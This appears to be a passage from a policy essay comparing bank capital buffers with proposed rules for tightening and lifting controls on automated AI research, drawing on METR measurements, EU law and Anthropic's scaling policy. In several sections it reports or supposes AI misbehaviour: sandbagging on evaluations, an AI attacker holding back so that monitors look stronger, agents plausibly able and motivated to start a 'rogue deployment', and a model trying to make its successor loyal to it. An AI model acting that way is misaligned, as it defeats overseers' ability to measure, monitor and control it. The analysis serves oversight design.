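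Few other countries had a buffer to cut. Of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions, eight had one in force or had announced one, and seven of those eight reduced or cancelled it in the first quarter of 2020, according to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). The formula tracks excessive borrowing, so it could not have predicted a pandemic. The two earlier releases had followed political events, such as Britain's vote in 2016 to leave the European Union. Regulators could use their judgement to release the buffer in response to dangers that the formula does not measure. But by 2022 none of them had released it in the situation it was designed for, a credit boom that ends in heavy bank losses.

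Banks seem to have cut lending to protect their capital. *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021) compared banks whose capital was less than three percentage points above their total requirement, including all buffers, with banks that had more room. The first group's lending to companies was 2.7 percentage points lower. Companies that depended on those banks ended up borrowing 5.3% less than others, which suggests that many could not find another lender.

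After the authorities reduced capital requirements, the banks that benefited lent 3.1% more than comparable banks and charged companies 0.07 percentage points less interest. However, only €20 billion of the €140 billion of capital that regulators freed in the euro area came from the countercyclical buffer and similar system-wide buffers. The rest came from changes to requirements for individual banks, so the result is weak evidence about the countercyclical buffer.

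Bedayo and Galán (2024), in *The impact of the countercyclical capital buffer on credit*, studied this buffer separately, using data from 170 banks in 25 EU countries. Releasing the buffer raised loan growth by up to 0.65 percentage points at the banks with the least capital above their requirements, and the effect lasted about nine months. Earlier increases in the buffer had reduced lending only briefly, and only at the banks shortest of capital. The Basel Committee found weaker evidence for this buffer than for other capital relief, possibly because so few countries had used it. Governments were also guaranteeing loans at the time, and central banks were offering cheap funding. The studies adjust for these measures but cannot completely separate their effects from those of capital relief.

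A bank can use its buffer without an official release. According to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page, a bank whose capital falls into the buffer faces limits on payments such as dividends but can otherwise operate normally. Banks still avoid using the buffer. In a survey of 20 jurisdictions, the Basel Committee counted only 26 banks that had done so since 2017. Most seem to have been small, and they generally did so because they were in trouble, not by choice. Investors may see using the buffer as a sign of weakness. An official release removes that stigma because it applies to every bank at once, and it lets banks lend more without breaching anything.

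### A buffer for normal times

Most members of the Basel Committee had nothing to release in March 2020 because their buffers were zero. Many regulators have since adopted a "positive neutral" rate, which applies even when risks are neither high nor low. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had such a rate or were introducing one, with targets between 0.5% and 2%. Britain and the Czech Republic already had one before the pandemic. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero in March 2020. A year later, it adopted a neutral rate of 2% because it judged that the cut had supported lending.

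A neutral rate also allows for errors in measurement, because regulators who are slow to recognise a boom still have some capital in place when it ends. Bank of England analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007, well above the formula's maximum of 2.5%.

The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the guidance now in force, keeps the credit-to-GDP gap as a reference point. It also keeps the notice period for increases and the immediate effect of cuts, and leaves the neutral rate optional. Poland was due to reach a neutral rate of 2% in September 2026, and Spain a neutral rate of 1% in October. EU rules may soon change further. In December 2025 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, recommended merging the countercyclical buffer and a separate buffer for other system-wide risks into a single releasable buffer. The EBA, the EU's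 banking regulator, made a similar proposal in June 2026.

### Releasing a control when danger strikes

Estonia's version of the buffer has a base rate of 1% plus a cyclical part. If the risks from a boom fade smoothly, the central bank can remove the cyclical part in steps and keep the base. If a deep recession or financial shock threatens large losses, the central bank can cut the whole buffer to zero immediately.

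A restriction on automated AI research would end for the opposite reason, because the danger had passed or society had become better able to withstand it. Bank capital is a reserve that is put to use when it is released, whereas a rule that keeps the newest models out of AI research protects people only while it is in force. If regulators lifted the rule because AI systems had begun to cause serious harm, they would speed up the research producing those systems.

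The cautious choice is therefore to release early in banking and late in AI. A bank regulator who is unsure whether a crisis has started can reasonably cut the buffer requirement at once, because waiting could let a shortage of credit deepen a recession. The capital stays in the banks unless they pay it out, and the regulator can raise the requirement again later. An AI regulator who is unsure whether a danger has passed has reason to wait, because some harms from releasing too early may be irreversible.

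AI controls should also reverse the buffer's notice periods, giving notice before limits are loosened rather than before they are tightened. If companies had a year's warning of tighter limits on AI research, the danger could outgrow the limits before they took effect, and companies would have a year to rush research through (the magnet effect). Notice before a release would do less harm and give evaluators time to object.

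The emergency exemption in annawang's waiting-period scheme is a narrow AI counterpart to prompt release. A model released early to counter a harmful one would be a reserve in the same sense as bank capital, but all other research would stay restricted.

The gradual release that Basel allows when risks fade is a better precedent for AI, but regulators have little experience with it because every release up to 2022 was a response to a shock. The buffer's record shows that officials can act within days in an emergency, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can recognise that a danger has passed.

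### Mehta's capability buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the Basel system to AI models that companies use internally, including for research. Macro-prudential regulation addresses risks that build up across a whole financial system, which a regulator might miss by examining one bank at a time. Mehta argues that AI policy can miss system-wide risks in the same way, because companies' safety policies and most proposed rules deal with individual models.

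In this proposal, a "buffer" is a set of safeguards that become stricter as a model's risk increases. They include isolation from networks, fewer software tools, slower deployment and more independent audits. The risk measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), resembles risk-weighted assets. It multiplies the effective computing power used to train a model by the model's autonomy and reach, each scored from 0 to 1. Two other scores measure how many hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Hours count for less if the testers work for the company or have limited access to the model.

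Mehta considers a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Regulators use these upper values, which give an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵. The agent has also had only 588 weighted hours of testing, below the minimum of 1,000, and its consistency is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It therefore loses access to the pipeline that feeds production software until an independent audit, and it may not gain new users or tools.

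The example implies several ways out of the restrictions. Fuller disclosure could bring the model below the top tier if it confirmed the central estimates. The company could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with 412 hours of testing by fully independent testers with complete access, or with almost 1,400 hours by its own testers, whose hours count for 0.3 each. This gives a restricted company a reason to produce evidence and let outsiders check it. But isolation alone might lower the ECAR score. If cutting off the pipeline reduced the upper estimate of reach to 0.15, the score would fall to 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the top tier, and rise again once the pipeline reopened. Here the two other scores would prevent an immediate release, because a low value on either raises the required safeguards.

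### The Capability Surge Index

The countercyclical part of the proposal depends on the Capability Surge Index, which measures how fast the combined ECAR of the leading companies has risen over the past few weeks to few quarters. Two faster inputs supplement it: how quickly AI agents are improving on standard tests, and whether any model has crossed a danger threshold declared in advance.

The index has the same role as the credit-to-GDP gap. Officials must respond to it in public, but they keep the final decision under guided discretion. Controls tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows. Mehta also lets a failed danger test tighten the controls at once, without waiting for the index, and proposes no equally fast way to relax them. This reverses the Basel arrangement, in which regulators cut the buffer quickly and raise it slowly, and it fits AI better. The proposal does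 not specify the index levels at which controls would tighten or relax.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. AI capability has no equivalent of a bank's auditable balance sheet, and markets do not continuously price an AI company's risk as they do a bank's. Capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so officials have less time for judgement. If bank buffers fail, a central bank can still lend to the banks, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread. Mehta also concedes that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and could create false assurance, so he or she wants to test them in a voluntary pilot before regulators rely on them.

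These limits omit the difference in timing. Mehta presents the AI controls as serving the same function as the countercyclical buffer, but they reproduce only its tightening during a boom, not its release in a crisis. That omission is sensible, but it means the evidence from March 2020 cannot support the proposal's provisions for relaxing controls.

A plateau also doesn't reliably show that danger has passed, because the index measures the speed of progress and many dangers depend on the level AI has reached. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous if its successor is only slightly better. The index is a better guide to dangers that come from speed, such as new capabilities arriving faster than society can build defences. A pause in progress gives people time to build them, so it could be reasonable to loosen a control meant to provide that time.

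Growth rates can also be volatile. The Basel Committee preferred the credit-to-GDP gap to credit growth partly because a measure based on levels is smoother from quarter to quarter. An index of AI progress over a few weeks could jump whenever a company finished a large model, and controls tied to it might switch on and off repeatedly. The controls could also cause this switching, since limits on automated research would lower the index, which could lead to the controls being released and the index rising again.

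ECAR could also miss a surge. Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, their autonomy scores would not change, and their combined ECAR would rise only if computing power did. The tests of AI agents might still reveal the surge. The long-term trend in the Basel formula has a similar weakness, because it gradually adjusts to high debt, which then counts as normal. In Britain the trend rose from 122% of GDP in 2004 to 150% in 2009.

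### Would controls that relax last longer?

Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax during plateaus are more likely to survive changes of government than a permanent ratchet, which only tightens. This is plausible, since companies and politicians may tolerate a restriction more readily if they have seen it loosen before, but Mehta offers no direct evidence for it. The paper's examples of political change include President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. These examples show that a new government can undo a framework, but not whether frameworks that relax are more likely to survive.

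Releasing a control need not mean giving it up, at least if the authority keeps the power to impose it again and has said in advance that it expects to. The history of the countercyclical capital buffer gives this argument some support. By May 2022, five of the seven jurisdictions that had cut their buffers in early 2020 had begun to restore them. Britain has released its buffer twice and rebuilt it both times.

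But bank regulators have also moved towards a permanent minimum buffer, because they found that a buffer which returns to zero in calm times may be missing when they need it. Many now want to keep 1% or 2% in place at all times. An AI control could likewise loosen during a plateau without disappearing. For example, reporting and outside testing could stay in force after limits on research use ended.

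Political pressure to relax controls would probably be strongest during a surge, when companies have the most to gain from using their newest models. Banks want relief in a crisis, when their regulators also want to give it, but AI companies would want relief just when controls were due to tighten under Mehta's index. A record of earlier relaxations might help officials resist, but they will not have one if the first surge comes before any plateau.

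## Which measurements could justify lifting a control on automated AI research

Hospital admissions fell after each wave of COVID-19, so health officials could wait for a low number before they lifted a lockdown. AI regulators can't count on the capabilities of AI models falling in the same way. A trained model keeps its abilities, and its developer normally replaces it only with a better one. Measured capability would rise past the release threshold and then the trigger, and might never come back down.

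Capability readings can fall without a decline in capability. Evaluators sometimes correct their statistics, and a company can withdraw a model that it still has and could switch back on. A control meant to end therefore needs a signal that can improve while capability rises, or a threshold that moves up as society becomes better protected.

### What evaluators can measure now

The most direct measurement is the share of research work that AI systems do. Anthropic itself reported the rise from 1% to 26% that Chan and colleagues cite. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the company has published a graph of the percentage of tasks at several levels of automation. They extended the trend and concluded that by late 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

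The share is easy to understand, but it depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and where it draws the line between high-level and closer supervision. It also cannot exceed 100%, while the danger can keep growing after the share reaches that limit. It measures how people and AI systems divide the work, not how quickly models improve as a result.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,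 which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The table gives the recent rate of improvement as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

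METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

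When a reading lies close to a threshold, people can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

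METR also measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which it calls a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. The model then attempts each task six times. The evaluators fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This average can cover very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

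The error grows as models outgrow the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few long tasks, and evaluators had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also change the estimate. Capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, according to METR's (2026) note on its statistical model. *How to game the METR plot* describes a 2025 case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours.

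*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks, that the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. But METR's time-horizon tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that the horizons benchmarks imply at 80% reliability were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. A threshold in hours would therefore have to specify the kind of work.

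Epoch AI's independent benchmarks, which IFP cites, showed no general speed-up in August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. Both results could be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that internal models rule out this reading. A control on AI research concerns models that companies use before releasing them, so a signal based only on public models would come late. The benchmarks could also explain part of the difference, since METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

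Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers are weak evidence. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Experiments can instead underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in its productivity study were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, which probably lowered the study's estimate.

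### The gap these errors would require

Suppose a control triggers when AI research runs at twice its earlier speed. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17%. In the earlier weekly example, a gap of two standard deviations between the trigger and release thresholds limited the control to about two switches a year. The same gap here would put the release threshold at roughly 1.5, so the restriction could end while research was still running about 50% faster than before.

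This gap is wide enough only if the evaluators keep the same method. Adding other developers' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, which would end the restriction without any change at Anthropic. Estimates from Anthropic's index differ by a factor of 2.6 depending on how it is analysed. A gap wide enough to cover that difference would put the release threshold at 0.76, a slower pace of research than before the acceleration. Regulators should therefore settle on one method before the control takes effect, so that nobody can get the control lifted by reanalysing the same data.

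Time horizons would need an even wider gap between the trigger and release thresholds. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so two standard deviations are almost two doublings. With a trigger at 12 hours, the release threshold would be about 3.3 hours. At the current doubling time, that gap is nearly seven months of progress, so a company could get back below the release threshold only by returning to models about seven months old.

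Successive readings would probably vary less than these calculations assume, because they would use many of the same tasks and the same estimates of how long those tasks take humans. A narrower gap between the thresholds might then be enough to keep the control from switching on and off repeatedly, but any shared error would persist from one reading to the next. Readings would also be less frequent than in the weekly example, since METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model.

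### The rate of progress

The rate of progress, unlike the level of capability, can fall if ideas become harder to find or experiments have to wait for computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and the Capability Surge Index would also measure growth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, so a regulator should not expect a slowdown soon.

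Measuring the rate requires an evaluator with regular access to unreleased models and a supply of tests that those models have not mastered. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the tasks and have little room to score higher. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off just as they would if progress had stalled. A regulator who did not replace the tests in time could lift the control just as research was speeding up.

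A company could also create a false plateau by keeping its best model out of the tests, or by training models to do badly at them, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They could train the model further on AI research tasks, assuming that a hidden ability returns much faster than a new one develops. They could also have AI auditors search all the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. This search would not catch a model that held back without such training, so auditors would still need to test models with further training.

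Sandbagging is especially a problem when deciding whether to lift a control, because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. So evaluators should try harder to draw out a model's abilities when a company asks to have a control lifted than when they check whether the model has crossed the trigger threshold.

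### The strength of safeguards and oversight

OpenAI has already stated a condition based on safeguards but gave no numerical threshold. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated research intern and wrote that any decision to go further must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices.

Control over AI agents improves when monitoring covers more of what they do, monitors catch more harmful actions, and people can reliably stop an agent. It gets worse if a new model finds a way around the monitors or the company gives its agents more access. Outside evaluators can measure much of this by attacking the safeguards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production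 systems, but METR has not verified this. A release rule should require the evaluators to repeat the attack, because a company's report of a repair is much weaker evidence than a failed attack.

The company could prepare for the particular attacks it expects, or assign extra staff to monitoring during the test and remove them afterwards. Surprise tests would make both harder. If evaluators use an AI model to attack the safeguards, it could also distort the result by not trying its best, because the monitors would catch it easily and look stronger than they are. This possibility deserves attention because METR's first study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running without human knowledge.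 Human experts should therefore carry out some of the attacks.

### Capability relative to defences or public models

A regulator could compare what an AI system can do with what society can withstand. The danger from an AI that finds software flaws falls when maintainers repair them, even if the AI keeps improving. After maintainers use one model to repair important software, evaluators could let a newer model attack it and count the flaws that remain. Cybersecurity agencies are well suited to judge this test, and public health agencies could assess defences against engineered viruses.

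This signal falls only if defences improve faster than the threat, which is difficult if the relevant capability doubles every few months and may not happen at all in some fields. IFP calls a danger "offense-dominant" when people cannot develop or deploy defences against it in time. A control on a capability that poses such a danger would stay in force as long as that remained true. Companies and governments could also make the signal look better by counting money spent or software updates issued instead of testing whether attacks still work.

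IFP worries that a large gap between a company's internal models and the best public ones could concentrate economic or political power in that company. An evaluator could measure the gap by giving both the same tests, and a restriction meant to prevent such concentration could end once the public had access to comparable models.

But the distance would also close if the company published its most dangerous model, or if a rival published one of its own. Power would then be less concentrated, but more people could misuse the model. A small distance therefore supports lifting a control on unequal access but is a poor reason to lift one on biological or cyber risks.

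### An assessed level of risk

AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk directly, using the average estimate of outside assessors who have the same access as employees. That estimate would rise if a model tried to sabotage research, and fall if the company withdrew the model or adopted a safer design. It could therefore fall while capability rose, and it could cover several dangers at once.

The group's example limit of 1% risk a month for each company comes from a scenario in which progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The assessors in the scenario believe the scheme could reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If three companies each incur 1% a month for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.97¹⁸, or 42%. But the scheme would also slow progress, and if the 18 months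 became 30, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total as well.

Expert estimates can also change abruptly. Before METR's November assessment, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would already be speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Within days of the assessment, Lifland and colleagues all expected full research automation in 2027, and cited METR's work as the biggest reason. They may well have been right to change their minds, but a control tied to the average of a few such forecasters could switch after a single publication.

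The assessors' independence matters as much as their skill. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could press them to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because the result depends on judgement. METR's work at Anthropic shows how such pressure could arise even when everyone acts in good faith. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

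### Compute allocations first, safety cases later

Because risk assessment takes time to prepare, AI Futures Project would start with rules about computing power. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would also have to publish its safety results and most of the code. This would discourage it from passing off capabilities research as safety work, since competitors would benefit from anything it published.

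The government would adjust these minimums according to measurements of capability. If it considered only the level of capability, the minimums would tend only to rise. Considering the rate of progress as well would give it a reason to loosen them, but even a modest change would have a large effect. Lowering the customer minimum from 70% to 60% would triple the share left for capabilities, from 5% to 15%. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective share would double from 10% to 20%. A cautious regulator would therefore loosen the minimum by one or two points at a time.

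Auditors would have to see how the company uses its computers. Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. This check would have to be mandatory under a compute allocation rule.

AI Futures Project would generally introduce its options from the simplest to the most demanding. It would start with a temporary pause, unless catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away to skip it. It would then introduce either the compute minimums or a limit on the models that companies may use for research, but not both. Limits on risk would come last. Companies would meet them with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

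The group regards risk limits as the best system if assessors can run it well. A fixed compute allocation provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A safety case also focuses on the actual problem. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the company should withdraw that model, and a general slowdown is a poor substitute. However, compute rules are harder to manipulate and hard for a government to use against a single company. Assessments of near-term risk may also give companies too little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

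The order makes sense for imposing controls quickly, but it makes them harder to lift. A company can keep to a compute minimum for a year without becoming any safer, so compliance alone doesn't justify a release. Much of the justification would have to come from the safety cases, which arrive last. Governments would therefore need to train assessors and agree on methods before or during the pause. Otherwise, the simple controls could remain in place because nobody could judge whether to end them. AI Futures Project recommends that governments and companies start trying all of its proposals now.

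### A release while capability keeps rising

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A company on the illustrative ladder is under limits on research use, so its newest models may not take part in AI research. Every six months, assessors estimate the monthly risk of severe harm if the models were allowed to do so. They multiply the number of serious attempts by AI agents to evade control in a month, the share of attempts that the safeguards would miss, and the chance that a missed attempt would cause severe harm. The trigger is a risk of 1% a month. The restriction ends when two assessments in a row are below 0.5%.

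| Month | Time horizon | Attempts a month | Share missed | Chance of severe harm | Monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 2 | 20% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 80 hours | 3 | 10% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 160 hours | 4 | 2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 320 hours | 5 | 1% | 6% | 0.3% |

In the first six months, the company halves the share of attempts that its safeguards miss, but the risk does not change because the newer models make more attempts and could do more damage. By month 12, the safeguards have improved faster than the danger has grown. The second low assessment comes in month 18, and the company moves down to outside testing. By then, its models' time horizon is eight times as long as when the restriction began, so a release threshold based on time horizon would have kept the restriction in force.

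Evaluators can test the share of attacks missed better than the other figures. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, they could make 299 separate attacks and require the safeguards to catch every one, since safeguards that miss 1% would pass only 5% of the time. This standard is demanding, because safeguards would have to miss fewer than about one attack in 1,300 to have an 80% chance of passing. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack the evaluators had tried.

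Nobody can test the chance of severe harm in the same way. If that chance were three times as high as the assessors estimated, the risk in month 18 would be 0.9%, and the restriction should have stayed. A regulator who distrusts that estimate could base the decision to lift the restriction on the share missed alone, and require a lower share for each more capable model.

The release would not be permanent either. Once the company was using its newest models for research again, the time horizon might double every 3.6 months instead of every six. If each doubling still added one attempt a month and one percentage point to the chance of severe harm, as in the table, and the safeguards still missed 1% of attempts, the risk would reach the trigger again after about 16 months. The company would have to keep improving its safeguards to avoid being restricted again, and the assessors would have to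 retest them with each new model.

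## What AI laws and company policies say about lifting a restriction

European law lets an AI company ask regulators to reconsider a model's risk status, but only after six months and only for new reasons. Anthropic may change many of its own safeguards at any time if it reports the change. In June 2026, the US government held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models. Both companies released them within three weeks, but officials never published the standard the models had to meet. None of these arrangements includes a measured value at which a restriction on AI research would end.

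### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to take extra steps if a model poses "systemic risk". They must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They may still sell the model and use it for research, so the status is more like the illustrative ladder's reporting and testing levels than its limits on research use.

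Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* provides two ways for a general-purpose AI model to qualify as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

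Training compute is a simple trigger, but it cannot also be a release signal because it is a running total that further training can only increase. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and two years later achieves the same abilities in a new model with 0.4 × 10²⁵. The old model stays above the presumption's threshold for as long as it exists, even though the equally capable new model falls below it.

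When notifying the Commission that the old model has passed the compute threshold, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the 10²⁵ threshold as technology changes. If it raised the threshold, some older models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though their capabilities had not changed.

A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess a model that the Commission designated by its own decision. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, and to wait at least six months before asking. The Commission must consider the request but need not reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, according to the copy of the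 article at activeMind.legal.

The six months are a minimum, and the wait could be much longer because the paragraph sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. A provider with a good case could therefore remain under the extra duties simply because officials were slow.

It is also unclear which new reasons would succeed. The Act's criteria for designation include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. Only the number of users is likely to fall. The criteria do not include stronger safeguards, so a provider that had made its model much safer would have to persuade the Commission to look beyond the criteria or amend them.

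### The Digital Services Act

EU lawmakers wrote a more exact release rule for large online platforms, whose user numbers can fall. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must meet the law's strictest duties. The Commission removes a platform from this group only if its user count stays below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. The duties then end four months after the Commission notifies the platform.

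The trigger and release thresholds are the same, but a platform must stay below the threshold for a year before its designation ends, which prevents it from repeatedly losing and regaining the designation. Platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as an average over the preceding six months, so a year below the threshold may include only two separate readings. That is enough for a number that changes slowly, especially since the Commission can designate the platform again if it grows. The Commission applied the rule in May 2025, when it ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video platform.

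A one-year rule of this kind could suit the pace of AI research, but a year is a long time to wait before reconsidering a restriction if AI models improve every few months.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, defines a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates to twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and to twice the fastest extended pace observed without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

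Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. At twice that pace, the improvement in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The threshold is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* such a doubling. On November 10, 2026, the company said in a share filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a forecast, while the earlier assessment covered only one model.

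A forecast is a sensible trigger because benchmarks show acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had missed such an acceleration before. But a forecast also makes it harder to judge when to lift a restriction. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without a date and a figure, nobody can later show that the forecast was wrong and that any measures based on it should end.

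In practice, there are few restrictions to lift, because none of the measures Anthropic plans at the threshold limits the use of its models in AI research. The company plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve the attacks it uses to test its own safeguards, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, including protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

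### When Anthropic would delay development

Anthropic does promise to delay development in one situation involving this threshold. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one.

The delay can end if Anthropic makes the safety argument or stops believing that it has a significant lead. The second condition does not depend on whether the model has become safer. A rival's progress would end the delay, although two companies with such models are probably more dangerous than one. Anthropic reasons that a responsible company that stops while others continue only gives the lead to less careful developers.

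The commitment may not apply often. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A lead that short would be hard to establish with clear evidence, and might disappear before Anthropic finished its safety argument.

Anthropic separately commits that, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. This is a better release condition because the company has to improve its safeguards to meet it.

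These commitments do not cover the postponement of pretraining until January. Anthropic will use the time to fix security vulnerabilities, set up restricted computing clusters, clean its training data and replace some outside software, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). An auditor could check most of these tasks, so they would make good release conditions, but Anthropic has not made them conditions and will judge its own progress.

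### The precautionary safeguards of May 2025

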